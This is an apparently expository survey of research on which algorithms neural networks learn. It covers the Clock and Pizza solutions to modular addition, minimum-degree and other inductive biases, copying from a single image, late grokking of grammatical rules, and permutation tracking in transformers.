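When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, but some come close. For p = 59, the numbers a = 1 and b = 30 are 29/59 of a turn apart at frequency 1. At frequency 2 they are 58/59 of a turn apart, which puts them almost in the same place. The table gives the length of their midpoint vector at five frequencies.

| Frequency | Extra factor for the pair (1, 30) |
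|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.080 |
| 17 | 0.437 |
| 44 | 0.389 |

The last three are the main frequencies in Model A, Zhong and colleagues' example of a Pizza network. Frequency 3 contributes almost nothing for this pair, but the other two still favour the right answer. At any single frequency, four of the 59 possible differences between a and b give a factor below 0.1. Those four differences vary with the frequency, so when one circle contributes little, others can compensate.

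Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing circles from the embedding. With only one circle left, Model A got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With its three main circles left, it got 99.7% right.

Model A also had three fainter circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. The contribution of such a circle to the score is proportional to

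−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle, −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so the fainter circle supports the right answer where the main one is weak. On other pairs, the fainter circle can work against the right answer, but the main circle is strong there. For instance, the Pizza factor alone ranges from 0 to 1, but subtracting 0.42 · cos(w(a − b)) from it gives a combined factor between 0.42 and 0.72.

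With enough of this correction, a Pizza network's output looks like a Clock network's. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with constant attention, the design that had produced Pizza networks. In their main network, the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula for 86%. They then split each ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half. For the absolute-value half alone, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% and the Clock formula for 85%. Each neuron carried out the Pizza algorithm at its main frequency, and a weaker response at twice that frequency supplied the correction for the weak pairs.

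The correction mattered much less in Model A, which was still 99.7% accurate without the fainter circles. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles help early in training and that weight decay later removes most of their influence. The comparison with Yip and colleagues fits this explanation, since their weight decay was 200 times weaker (0.01 instead of 2), but no one has tested the explanation directly.

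Yip and colleagues also explained how the MLP doubles the angle. Each neuron shifts the incoming angle by its own phase φ and applies ReLU. It then contributes to the logit for answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running over one full turn. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. In the main network, each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, and the sum was within 3 to 5% of the integral at all four frequencies.

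Of the 151 networks trained, 100 had the same main frequency in every neuron's input and output, as the explanation requires. In those 100, the approximation errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles. The explanation therefore describes most of these networks well, but not all.

### Turning attention up and down

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what decides between the two algorithms. They introduced an attention rate α, which blends a head's learned attention weights M with a table of ones, J:

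M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

The transformer has ordinary attention at α = 1. At α = 0, it gives every symbol a weight of 1 whatever the input, so the heads just add up information from a and b. Model A had α = 0, and Model B, the example of a Clock network, had α = 1.

"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to classify hundreds of networks automatically. One is gradient symmetricity, which compares how the logit for c responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. It is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. If a network's output depends only on the sum of the two vectors, the gradients are identical, so a Pizza network scores close to 1.

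Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A pure Pizza network with one frequency scores 0, because a − b determines that logit.

| | Model A (α = 0) | Model B (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
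| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues treat a distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of a Pizza and a higher one as typical of a Clock. High gradient symmetricity rules out a Clock.

In practice, neither measure has a clean value for the Clock. In a perfect Clock, the right answer would always have the same logit, so distance irrelevance would be zero divided by zero. The measured value therefore depends on whatever variation remains in that logit. For gradient symmetricity, the Clock formula implies a similarity of cos(w(a − b)) between the two gradients, which averages zero over all pairs. Model B's 33% is well above that, so it probably processed the inputs partly as a Pizza would.

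In one-layer transformers of width 128, raising the attention rate switched the typical solution from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports training transformers of width 1,024 with ordinary attention and, after several tries, obtaining a Pizza with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. So although ordinary attention makes the Clock more likely, it doesn't guarantee it.

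These comparisons leave out most of the successful networks. Zhong and colleagues counted the embeddings as circular in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, and in 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks had embeddings that formed lines or looping curves, and the team left those networks' algorithms for later work.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers an explanation for the looping curves. Zhong and colleagues had plotted the embeddings along their strongest directions, two or three at a time. If one direction follows frequency 8 and another follows frequency 35, the plot shows a looping curve even though the network has a circle at each frequency.

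This explains the pictures better than it explains the 34%. The circularity score measures each of the four strongest directions separately, so a direction with a single frequency gets full marks whatever the others contain. A low score requires a direction that mixes frequencies, which can happen when two circles are almost equally strong, because the method for finding the strongest directions then cannot reliably separate them. The pass mark is 99.5%, so slight mixing is enough to exclude a network, and some of the excluded networks may have been ordinary Clocks or Pizzas.

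### The claim of a universal algorithm

The same 2025 paper argues that MLPs, Pizza networks and Clock networks all follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set, and only 10 is in both sets.

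A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to divide by, but frequencies can do a similar job. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it only 1/59 of a turn round the circle, because 17 × 7 is 119, or 1 modulo 59. The numbers nearest to 0 on that circle are therefore 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. The paper calls a set of neighbours like this an approximate coset. The neighbours differ at each of Model A's frequencies:

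| Frequency | Numbers within two places of 0 on the circle |
|---|---|
| 17 | 45, 52, 0, 7, 14 |
| 3 | 19, 39, 0, 20, 40 |
| 44 | 51, 55, 0, 4, 8 |

If the right answer is 0, each frequency narrows the choice to a neighbourhood, and together they leave only 0, the one number in all three sets. A real neuron responds to a wider band, most strongly in the middle.

The evidence comes from fitting individual neurons. In the first layer, before the activation function, almost every neuron's value was close to

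cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

where φ_L and φ_R are the neuron's phases for the first and second number. The team replaced the neurons in MLPs and transformers with fitted curves, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays. In transformers, neurons in later layers also needed terms in a + b.

A test with modulus 66 further supports the comparison with the theorem. Because 66 is not prime, some frequencies divide the numbers into exact remainder classes, and networks of every architecture learned those frequencies more often than others.

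Architecture still affected one aspect of the solution, the number of frequencies used. MLPs with one hidden layer and no embedding table used every available frequency, which is about 30 for moduli near 60. MLPs with a trainable embedding table or more hidden layers used only a few. The team does not know why the number differs.

The claim is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. The paper compares its abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and accepts that very different Clock or Pizza circuits could compute the features. The abstract algorithm excludes a lookup table, but it does not specify the step in which the Clock and the Pizza differ, where a network combines two inputs represented on circles into their sum.

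### Discs and doughnuts

Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers with uniform attention and those with learned attention use the same algorithm, and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They base this on the shape formed by a group of neurons with the same frequency. Each input pair (a, b) gives every neuron in the group a value, and these values place the pair as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The 3,481 points together form the shape.

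Their theorem predicts this shape from the phases. Expanding the formula for one neuron gives

cos φ_L cos(wa) − sin φ_L sin(wa) + cos φ_R cos(wb) − sin φ_R sin(wb)

If both phases equal φ in every neuron, this simplifies to

cos φ · (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − sin φ · (sin(wa) + sin(wb))

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two vectors, so the points fill a flat disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the group depends on four numbers, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where a determines the position one way round and b determines it the other way. Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

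The theorem assumes that every neuron has this simple form, that the two phases follow the same distribution, and that they vary continuously from neuron to neuron. The first assumption excludes the Clock, which needs a term that depends on a and b jointly, such as cos(w(a + b)), so the theorem alone cannot show that networks avoid the Clock. Whether they do depends on how well the simple form fits real neurons.

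It mostly fits well, even in Model B. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' original networks and plotted a group of neurons from each. Model B's group formed a filled disc, almost identical to Model A's, whereas a Clock's points would form a ring. However, some neurons in networks with learned attention also had a term in a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak extra non-linearity, so some of the Clock's multiplication takes place.

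When an MLP concatenates the embeddings of a and b instead of adding them, the shape of its learned representation changes to a torus. An MLP that adds the embeddings applies the same weights to both, which forces their phases to be equal. Concatenation gives a and b separate weights, so their phases can differ.

Attention is much closer to addition than to concatenation, because each head applies the same value weights to both numbers and only the attention weights differ. An attention weight can shrink one circle relative to the other but cannot rotate it. The phases can still differ slightly, for example because the second number also reaches the MLP directly through the residual stream.

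The difference in phases also affects the weak pairs. The formula for one neuron is equivalent to

2 cos((w(a − b) + φ_L − φ_R)/2) · cos((w(a + b) + φ_L + φ_R)/2)

With equal phases, the first factor is the same for every neuron in the group, so they are all weak on the same pairs. Independent phases make each neuron weak on different pairs, so the group as a whole is not weak on any pair. An MLP that concatenates the embeddings can therefore produce Clock-like logits without attention. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that such networks had high distance irrelevance, and that concatenating the embeddings gave radically different results from adding them.

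For the statistical comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks with one hidden layer, either in total across four architectures (according to the main text) or for each architecture (according to an appendix). For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that produced the strongest response. Neurons with equal phases respond most when a = b. They then used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much these results differed between architectures, and did the same for Zhong and colleagues' two measures. Larger values mean bigger differences.

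| Measure | Uniform and learned attention | Uniform attention and concatenating MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with the strongest response | 0.034 | 0.199 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.226 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.350 |

By the first measure, the two kinds of attention are nearly the same. They still differ in gradient symmetricity, and the paper's table labels that difference very strong, which contradicts its conclusion that the two are very close under all metrics. Under each of Zhong and colleagues' measures, some networks with learned attention were indistinguishable from networks with uniform attention, so neither measure can reliably identify an individual network's architecture.

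The networks with learned attention were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with uniform attention. This could have created some of the remaining difference between their results, or hidden some of it.

The team also examined networks with one to three layers, using a method that counts the holes in a shape. A disc has no holes, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. Networks that added the embeddings or used either kind of attention usually formed a disc in the first layer and moved towards a circle in later layers. The concatenating MLPs went directly from torus to circle. In all four architectures, the logits ended up roughly on a circle, with one position for each possible sum. The method sometimes classified the logits as a disc, but the cases the team checked by hand were rings with a hole too small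 for it to detect.

All of these studies describe networks after training with plenty of data. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs, and Zhong and colleagues on 80%, partly to speed up training. Such runs have no long delay before generalisation, so they can show that two architectures reach a similar solution but not that they take equally long. Hampton and colleagues found that fixing the attention made a transformer without normalisation generalise much sooner, which could be true even if both versions end up with the same disc.

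### What counts as the same algorithm

Some of the disagreement is about what "the same algorithm" means. Defining it as giving the same answers is too loose to be useful, because every fully accurate network would then have the same algorithm as a lookup table with all 3,481 entries.

Comparing logits is a stricter test, but the result depends on how much of the network one examines. Yip and colleagues' main network follows the Pizza formula within each main frequency, yet its complete logits are closer to the Clock formula, so someone who saw only the output would probably classify it as a Clock.

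Networks with uniform and learned attention have similar geometry, which differs from that of concatenation networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless regard all four architectures as variations on one solution, because the disc is a flattened torus and every network ultimately maps the torus to a circle. But addition modulo p is a map from pairs of positions on a circle to a single position, so any network that encodes numbers on circles and adds them correctly must carry out that map. We can therefore infer little about how the networks compute from the fact that they share it.

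The strictest criterion is that networks perform the same operations. Zhong and colleagues call the algorithms different in this sense because one multiplies and the other averages and takes absolute values. This distinction matters for predicting the networks' behaviour. When reduced to one circle, Model A failed on particular values of a − b, whereas Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

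This result is hard to reconcile with the disc in Model B's first layer, which should make its neurons weak on the same pairs as Model A's. However, Zhong and colleagues measured the final logits, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured values entering the MLP for a single frequency. The extra terms in a + b may be enough to remove the weakness by the time the signal reaches the logits. In that case, Model B would be a mixture of the two algorithms, as its gradient symmetricity of 33% also suggests. Zhong and colleagues allowed for hybrids, with some circles acting as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

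How a network combines its two inputs has the clearest effect in these experiments. Adding the embeddings forces equal phases, while concatenating them lets the phases differ. Switching from fixed to learned attention has a smaller effect, mostly on how symmetrically the network treats a and b.

### Whether the Pizza is a memorising detour

Yildirim describes the Pizza as fragmented and "memorization-heavy", in contrast to the structured Fourier solution of the Clock. He says a standard transformer's extra freedom lets it learn solutions like the Pizza, which delays generalisation. He attributes this view to Zhong and colleagues, but their results do not support it.

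The Pizza networks got every held-out pair right, which a memorised table could not do. The Pizza uses the same circular embeddings as the Clock. After Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's circles, the Pizza formula, which has no terms for individual pairs, explained about 99% of the variation in Model A's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Yip and colleagues proved limits on the MLP's error without running it on every input, because the same integral describes its behaviour on all of them.

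Yildirim also argues that the Pizza's fragmented regions are possible because vectors can vary in length. Zhong and colleagues varied attention and width, but not whether vectors could change length. In the Pizza, variation in the midpoint's length weakens the signal for some pairs and carries no information about their answers.

His own results with uniform attention also count against the idea that the Pizza is a detour that delays generalisation. Fixed attention favoured the Pizza most in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, so on that account it should have prolonged the delay, but his normalised transformers with uniform attention generalised without a long plateau. The comparison is indirect, because his networks had layer normalisation and Zhong and colleagues' did not.

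Yildirim's check for Fourier features cannot distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. He measured how much of the variation in the MLP's activations followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The highest figure for a single frequency component was about 54% with layer normalisation and 63% in the spherical transformer without weight decay. Both algorithms produce these functions, but the Pizza algorithm also multiplies them by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If all differences between a and b are equally common, the Clock formula accounts for about 81% of the variation in a pure Pizza score, so a Pizza network could do well on this check.

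The spherical transformer might even favour the Pizza algorithm. With a single frequency, dividing the midpoint vector by its length would remove the weak factor and leave only the direction, which is enough to compute the answer. With several frequencies, the projection would enlarge them all by the same factor. This would help with pairs that are weak at every frequency, but it would not change the balance between frequencies. Yildirim did not report gradient symmetricity or distance irrelevance for his networks, so it is unknown which algorithm they use.

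Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a transformer with ordinary attention, which gradually faded as the network settled on the Clock algorithm. This fits the idea of a detour, since it shows that the Pizza can be a stage on the way to another solution. But this network was replacing one general method with another, and it was trained on 80% of the pairs, so this does not explain why networks with less data spend so long memorising.

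## Which rule each architecture picks when the training data allow several

Some tasks, unlike modular addition, have training data that fit two or more sensible rules. The rule a network learns on such a task shows the network's inductive bias.

Suppose that every input is 1 or −1 and the experimenter labels each example with the product x₁ · x₂, but x₂ is always 1 in training. The labels then also equal x₁, so both x₁ and x₁ · x₂ fit perfectly. The two rules give opposite answers whenever x₂ is −1, and the experimenter can use such inputs to find out which one the network has learned. The network may also have learned a mixture, because

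(1 − α) · x₁ + α · x₁ · x₂

fits the training data for any α. The number α is called the leakage. It is 0 if the network has learned x₁ and 1 if it has learned the full product.

### The lowest-degree rule

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, found that several architectures learn something close to x₁. They explain this by degree. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs multiplied together, so x₁ has degree 1 and x₁ · x₂ has degree 2. Among the functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree solution puts the least weight on products of the highest degree, then on those of the next highest, and so on.

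A majority vote among three people shows how to find it:

1. The majority is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2, which has degree 3.
2. Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero, and adding any multiple of it changes none of the training answers.
3. Adding x₃/2 times this expression cancels the three-way product. The result is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2, which has degree 2.

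If voters 1 and 2 later both vote −1 and voter 3 votes 1, the majority is −1 but the minimum-degree solution gives 1. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) uses this task and three others from the same work to test whether transformers keep the higher-degree terms.

Abbe and colleagues prove their result for a random features model, an extreme case of lazy training in which the hidden weights keep their random starting values and only the readout learns. Each hidden unit responds slightly to every product of inputs. With d inputs, the average squared strength of its response to a product of k inputs is proportional to 1/dᵏ. To represent that product, the network needs readout weights whose squares add up to roughly dᵏ. With 100 inputs, that sum is about 100 for x₁ and 10,000 for x₁ · x₂. Gradient descent that starts with all readout weights at zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum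 of squares, so the network learns x₁ rather than x₁ · x₂.

The proof holds as the numbers of inputs and hidden units grow, for targets that depend on only a few inputs. The result also depends on the activation function. With squared units, single inputs and products of two inputs are about equally strong, so x₁ has no advantage. With ReLU, x₁ still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

The other proofs concern linear networks, which cannot multiply inputs together. The rules they can learn differ only in whether they use the frozen input, which is always 1, or an ordinary constant. Abbe and colleagues prove that two kinds of linear network barely use the frozen input if their starting weights are small enough. In the two-layer case, which needs an extra condition on the starting weights, this happens because the network first learns the constant added at its output, which leaves little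 to fit with the frozen input. It learns this constant first because the constant's gradient stays large however small the starting weights are.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. The team trained a transformer with attention in both directions on every allowed combination of 15 inputs. In all ten runs for each of three targets, it came very close to the minimum-degree solution. For instance, when the target was x₀ · x₁ and the two inputs were never both −1 in training, it learned x₀ + x₁ − 1, which gives −3 on the missing combination instead of the correct 1.

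An MLP with four hidden layers also preferred low degrees but kept some of the higher-degree terms. A two-layer network set up to change its features substantially during training did the same. Large learning rates could increase this leakage into higher-degree terms.

### Exceptions in transformers

A small change to the attention removed the preference in some cases. Abbe and colleagues let each position use information only from itself and earlier positions, as in most language models, and left out the vectors that mark position. They trained the transformer on the product of two of 16 inputs, with one of the two frozen at 1. The table gives the average leakage over ten runs for five of the eight placements they tried.

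| Target | Frozen input | Without position vectors | With position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ · x₁ | x₀ | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x₀ · x₁ | x₁ | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x₂ · x₈ | x₂ | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| x₁₄ · x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄ · x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.47 | 0.01 |

In two placements, the network learned a roughly equal mixture of the two rules. Abbe and colleagues do not explain why those two placements differ from the rest.

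The number of irrelevant inputs also affects which rule a given architecture learns. In one test, the target was a product of four inputs, one of them frozen. When the transformer received only those four, it almost recovered the full product. When it received slightly more inputs, it left the frozen one out of the product.

The preference for low degrees may explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. For example, if a network learns the product of three inputs only from cases with at most one −1, then x₁x₂x₃ equals x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, which has degree 1, on all the training data. With two −1s, the sum gives −3 instead of 1. Abbe and colleagues also used the preference to help an MLP learn, by training it first on inputs with few −1s and gradually adding inputs with more. It learned the product of 30 inputs, which the same MLP failed to learn from 100,000 examples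 in the usual random order.

Recent theory describes the bias in terms of sensitivity, the number of inputs that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The sensitivity of x₁ is 1 and that of x₁ · x₂ is 2, so a bias towards low sensitivity also favours x₁. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights always has some input where no single flip changes its answer. This implies that transformers should be practically unable to learn a function that returns its first input, since flipping that input always changes the answer. In the paper's experiments, however, transformers learned this function at practical input lengths. The simplicity bias of untrained networks is therefore only a rough guide to what trained ones can learn.

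### Counting, adding and multiplying

The minimum-degree result mostly concerns how strongly different networks are biased towards the same rule. In some earlier experiments, different architectures learned different rules. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained small transformers, convolutional networks and LSTMs to turn one sequence into another, often from a single example. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. They trained each network with 100 seeds.

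In one task, the training example was a string of the letter *a* repeated l times, and the correct output was *b* repeated 2l times. With l = 10, the network learns to turn 10 *a*s into 20 *b*s. Given 12 *a*s, it then produces 24 *b*s if it has learned to double, 22 if it has learned to add ten, and 20 if it always gives the same output. The table shows the percentage of seeds that followed each rule exactly on every test length from l − 3 to l + 3. The remaining seeds followed none of the three.

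| Training length l | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | Convolutional network and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% add | 97% constant | 100% constant |
| 10 | 95% add, 1% double | 40% add, 28% double, 18% constant | 100% constant |
| 15 | 7% add, 65% double | 15% add, 83% double | 100% constant |
| 20 | 94% double | 98% double | 100% constant |

The LSTMs changed rules as the example became longer, even though all three rules fitted the example perfectly at every length. In a simpler counting task, where l *a*s became l *b*s, all the LSTMs without attention learned to count when l was 40, but none did when l was 10. More than 90% of the convolutional networks and 97% of the transformers gave a constant output at every length.

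Kharitonov and Chaabouni call the constant output memorisation, but unlike the memorised table in modular addition, it is one of the simplest rules available. These transformers therefore did not learn a complicated rule in place of a simple one. The LSTM probably learned to count because it can add to a running total at every step.

Many networks followed no rule exactly, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured how easily each network learned a rule. They labelled the test examples according to the rule, added them to the training data a few at a time, and retrained the network after each addition. Before each addition, they recorded the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the new answers, then summed these values. A lower total means that the network learns the rule more easily. On the counting task with l = 10, no LSTM without attention followed either rule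 exactly, but the totals were 48.7 for the constant rule and 88.3 for the counting rule, so these networks favoured the constant rule.

The ranking of architectures changed with the task. In one task, networks were trained on strings such as *aaaabaaaa* to output *b*, which is both the middle symbol and the fifth. On strings of other lengths, 69% of the transformers output the middle symbol, while all the convolutional networks output the fifth. In another task, after training on 36 examples of a word meaning "three times" with different symbols, 75% of the convolutional networks applied the word correctly to new symbols, whereas 82% of the transformers ignored it.

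Training settings affected some of these preferences. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used strong dropout, switching off half of the internal values at random during training. With weak dropout, networks shifted from choosing the middle symbol to choosing by position. They suspect this is why McCoy, Frank and Linzen had earlier found that recurrent networks generalise by position. Changing the size of the network mattered less, switching a preference in only three of the 136 settings tested.

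Later comparisons support a lasting difference between recurrent networks and transformers, but neither type always does better. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) limited training and validation to strings of up to 40 symbols. LSTMs and simple recurrent networks identified most of the languages more accurately than transformers. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave trained networks new sequences in which each symbol depended on either the previous one or the previous three. Sequences of the first kind also fit a three-symbol rule, but transformers correctly used the simpler one-symbol rule. LSTMs needed much more capacity to do this consistently.

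### Copying a single image

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) studied an extreme case of ambiguity by training networks on a single picture of a handwritten 7, with the same picture as the desired output. A network could fit this example by learning to copy any image or by learning to draw that 7 whatever the input. They made sure that every architecture was able to copy, so capacity did not decide the outcome.

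| Architecture | Behaviour on new images |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | Mostly random noise |
| Fully connected, six layers | Tends towards the training image |
| Convolutional, up to about five layers | Copies fairly accurately |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | Picks out edges |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | Draws the training image |

The result for one fully connected layer follows from the gradient. Let x̂ be the training image, as a list of pixel values, and W₀ the starting weights. Training on x̂ changes only how the layer responds to the part of an image that resembles x̂. Any other image x therefore produces

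f(x) = c · x̂ + W₀(x − c · x̂), where c = (x̂ · x) / (x̂ · x̂)

The first term is a copy of the 7, scaled by how similar the new image is to it. The second term applies the random starting weights to the rest of the new image, and the result looks like noise.

A single convolutional layer does better because it uses the same small filter everywhere in the image. Each of the picture's 28 × 28 pixels supplies an equation that the filter has to satisfy, which gives 784 equations for the 25 weights in a 5 × 5 filter. Many of the equations are duplicates because much of the picture is blank, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the layer must learn to copy if 25 of them are independent. A 57 × 57 filter has 3,249 weights, too many for one picture to determine. In experiments with five layers, filters of that size led the network towards a constant output, and so did smaller training images.

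Sharing weights across positions therefore builds part of the rule into the network, much as a shared embedding table builds in symmetry for modular addition. This helps with copying because copying treats every pixel alike. But in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's counting task, where the answer depends on the whole string, convolutional networks gave a constant output. Weight sharing biases a network towards a particular kind of rule, so it helps only if the target rule is of that kind.

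The effect of depth is harder to explain. A deep linear network can compute only what a single linear layer can, yet the deep networks' outputs tended towards the training image while the single layer's tended towards noise, so depth must have changed which solution training reached. In an untrained 20-layer convolutional network, little usable information about the image survives past the sixth layer, so it may be easier for the later layers to output a fixed image than to recover the input. A 20-layer network did learn to copy reasonably well when trained on 60,000 digits instead of one.

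### A grammatical rule that appears late

These studies looked at networks after training. If a network changes rules during training, the result depends on when the experimenter stops training it. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found such a change in transformers trained to turn English statements into questions.

A network can be trained to turn statements into questions, so that "The cat can see the dogs that don't bark" becomes "Can the cat see the dogs that don't bark?" One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. Another moves the main clause's auxiliary, which requires knowing the sentence's structure. The two rules give the same result on all the training questions, but they differ on "The cat that doesn't sleep can see the dogs", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "can".

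Murty and colleagues trained transformers with two, four, six, eight and ten layers, using ten seeds for each depth and 300,000 steps. The networks soon handled new sentences like those in their training data. At that point, the best depth averaged less than 40% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules. With further training, its average rose to a little under 90%. On a second task, changing the tense of a verb, the best depth's average rose from below 50% to a little under 80%.

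Unlike the networks trained on modular addition, these networks were already accurate on new examples of the training type during the delay, so ordinary held-out accuracy could not have revealed the change. Murty and colleagues argue that earlier researchers concluded that transformers do not learn the structural rule because they stopped training too soon.

Depth also affected which rule the networks learned. Most seeds learned the structural rule at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. The width stayed the same, so the comparison is cleaner than Manir and Rupa's on modular addition. The weight norm, averaged over layers, grew during training at every depth and was largest in the shallow networks that never learned the structural rule. It therefore does not explain which networks succeed here, though it may play a role in modular addition. A measure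 of how closely a network's computation follows a tree was highest at the best depth.

Two later studies show that the rule a network picks depends partly on the training data. The original data include statements that the network only has to copy, and some of these have the sentence structure missing from the training questions. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) removed the copied statements, and transformers then did much worse on the sentences that distinguish the rules. On the tense task, removing the copied sentences made little difference. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that transformers favour the structural rule when more of the training sentences have clauses embedded in the middle. When the data supported competing rules, training was unstable and the outcome varied between seeds. An architecture's preference for grammatical structure is therefore hard to measure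 without controlling the mix of training sentences.

### Sharing weights across layers

In another experiment, changing the architecture allowed a network to learn a more general rule from the same data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a transformer on made-up facts and had it combine them in pairs. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should work out that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The two facts are called the first hop and the second hop.

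The training data covered 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The network saw each of the 40,000 facts on its own, but the training questions, which combined facts, drew on only 95% of them. The main run had 7.2 training questions for each fact in that 95%. The network can fit these data with a rule that combines any two facts, or with one that combines only facts that appeared in combinations during training.

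A standard eight-layer transformer fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on new questions about the 95% had never exceeded 9.2%. It took about 50 times as many steps to reach almost perfect accuracy on those questions. On questions about the remaining 5%, it showed no sign of success after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced this failure to where the network stores facts. The lower layers look up the first hop and pass on the entity that links the two facts, here Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second hop, for which they need their own copy of the second fact. Training leads them to store a fact only if it appears as the second hop of a training question, so they never store the remaining 5%.

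Storage may also explain why the network switches from memorising to the general method. The 95% amounts to 38,000 facts, and with 7.2 questions per fact, memorising means storing about 312,000 items. The general method needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. Weight decay favours the solution that needs less storage, and Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner. With 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

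The team then made the last four layers share weights with the first four, so anything stored for the first hop was also available for the second. The network began to answer questions about the remaining 5%, though much later than the others. The team tested this at one ratio of questions to facts. A standard transformer could compare two people's ages without shared weights, because it could look up both facts in the same layers at the same time.

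Two papers support the explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same pattern, in which models failed when the second fact had not appeared in that role. Passing the intermediate result through the lower layers again improved accuracy on both artificial and natural-language tasks. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) used transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. More repetitions during training let them learn longer chains of facts without extra weights. This benefit had a limit, as seven and eight repetitions both reached 16 hops. One such model needed long training to grok chains of up to four hops, then learned chains of up to 19 hops with very few further steps.

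### Two ways to track a permutation

Two networks with the same architecture can also learn different algorithms from the same data. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 successive rearrangements. This extends the S5 composition task, which has only two rearrangements.

The models learned one of two algorithms. The associative algorithm relies on the fact that

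a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

One layer combines neighbouring pairs, the next combines the results into groups of four, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, because 2⁷ is 128. Working through the sequence one rearrangement at a time would take about 100 layers, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model did this.

The other algorithm first finds the parity of the whole sequence of rearrangements. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The whole sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd rearrangements, so the model only has to count those modulo 2. The parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 60 of the 120 for five objects. The model then finds the right one by grouping, as in the associative algorithm.

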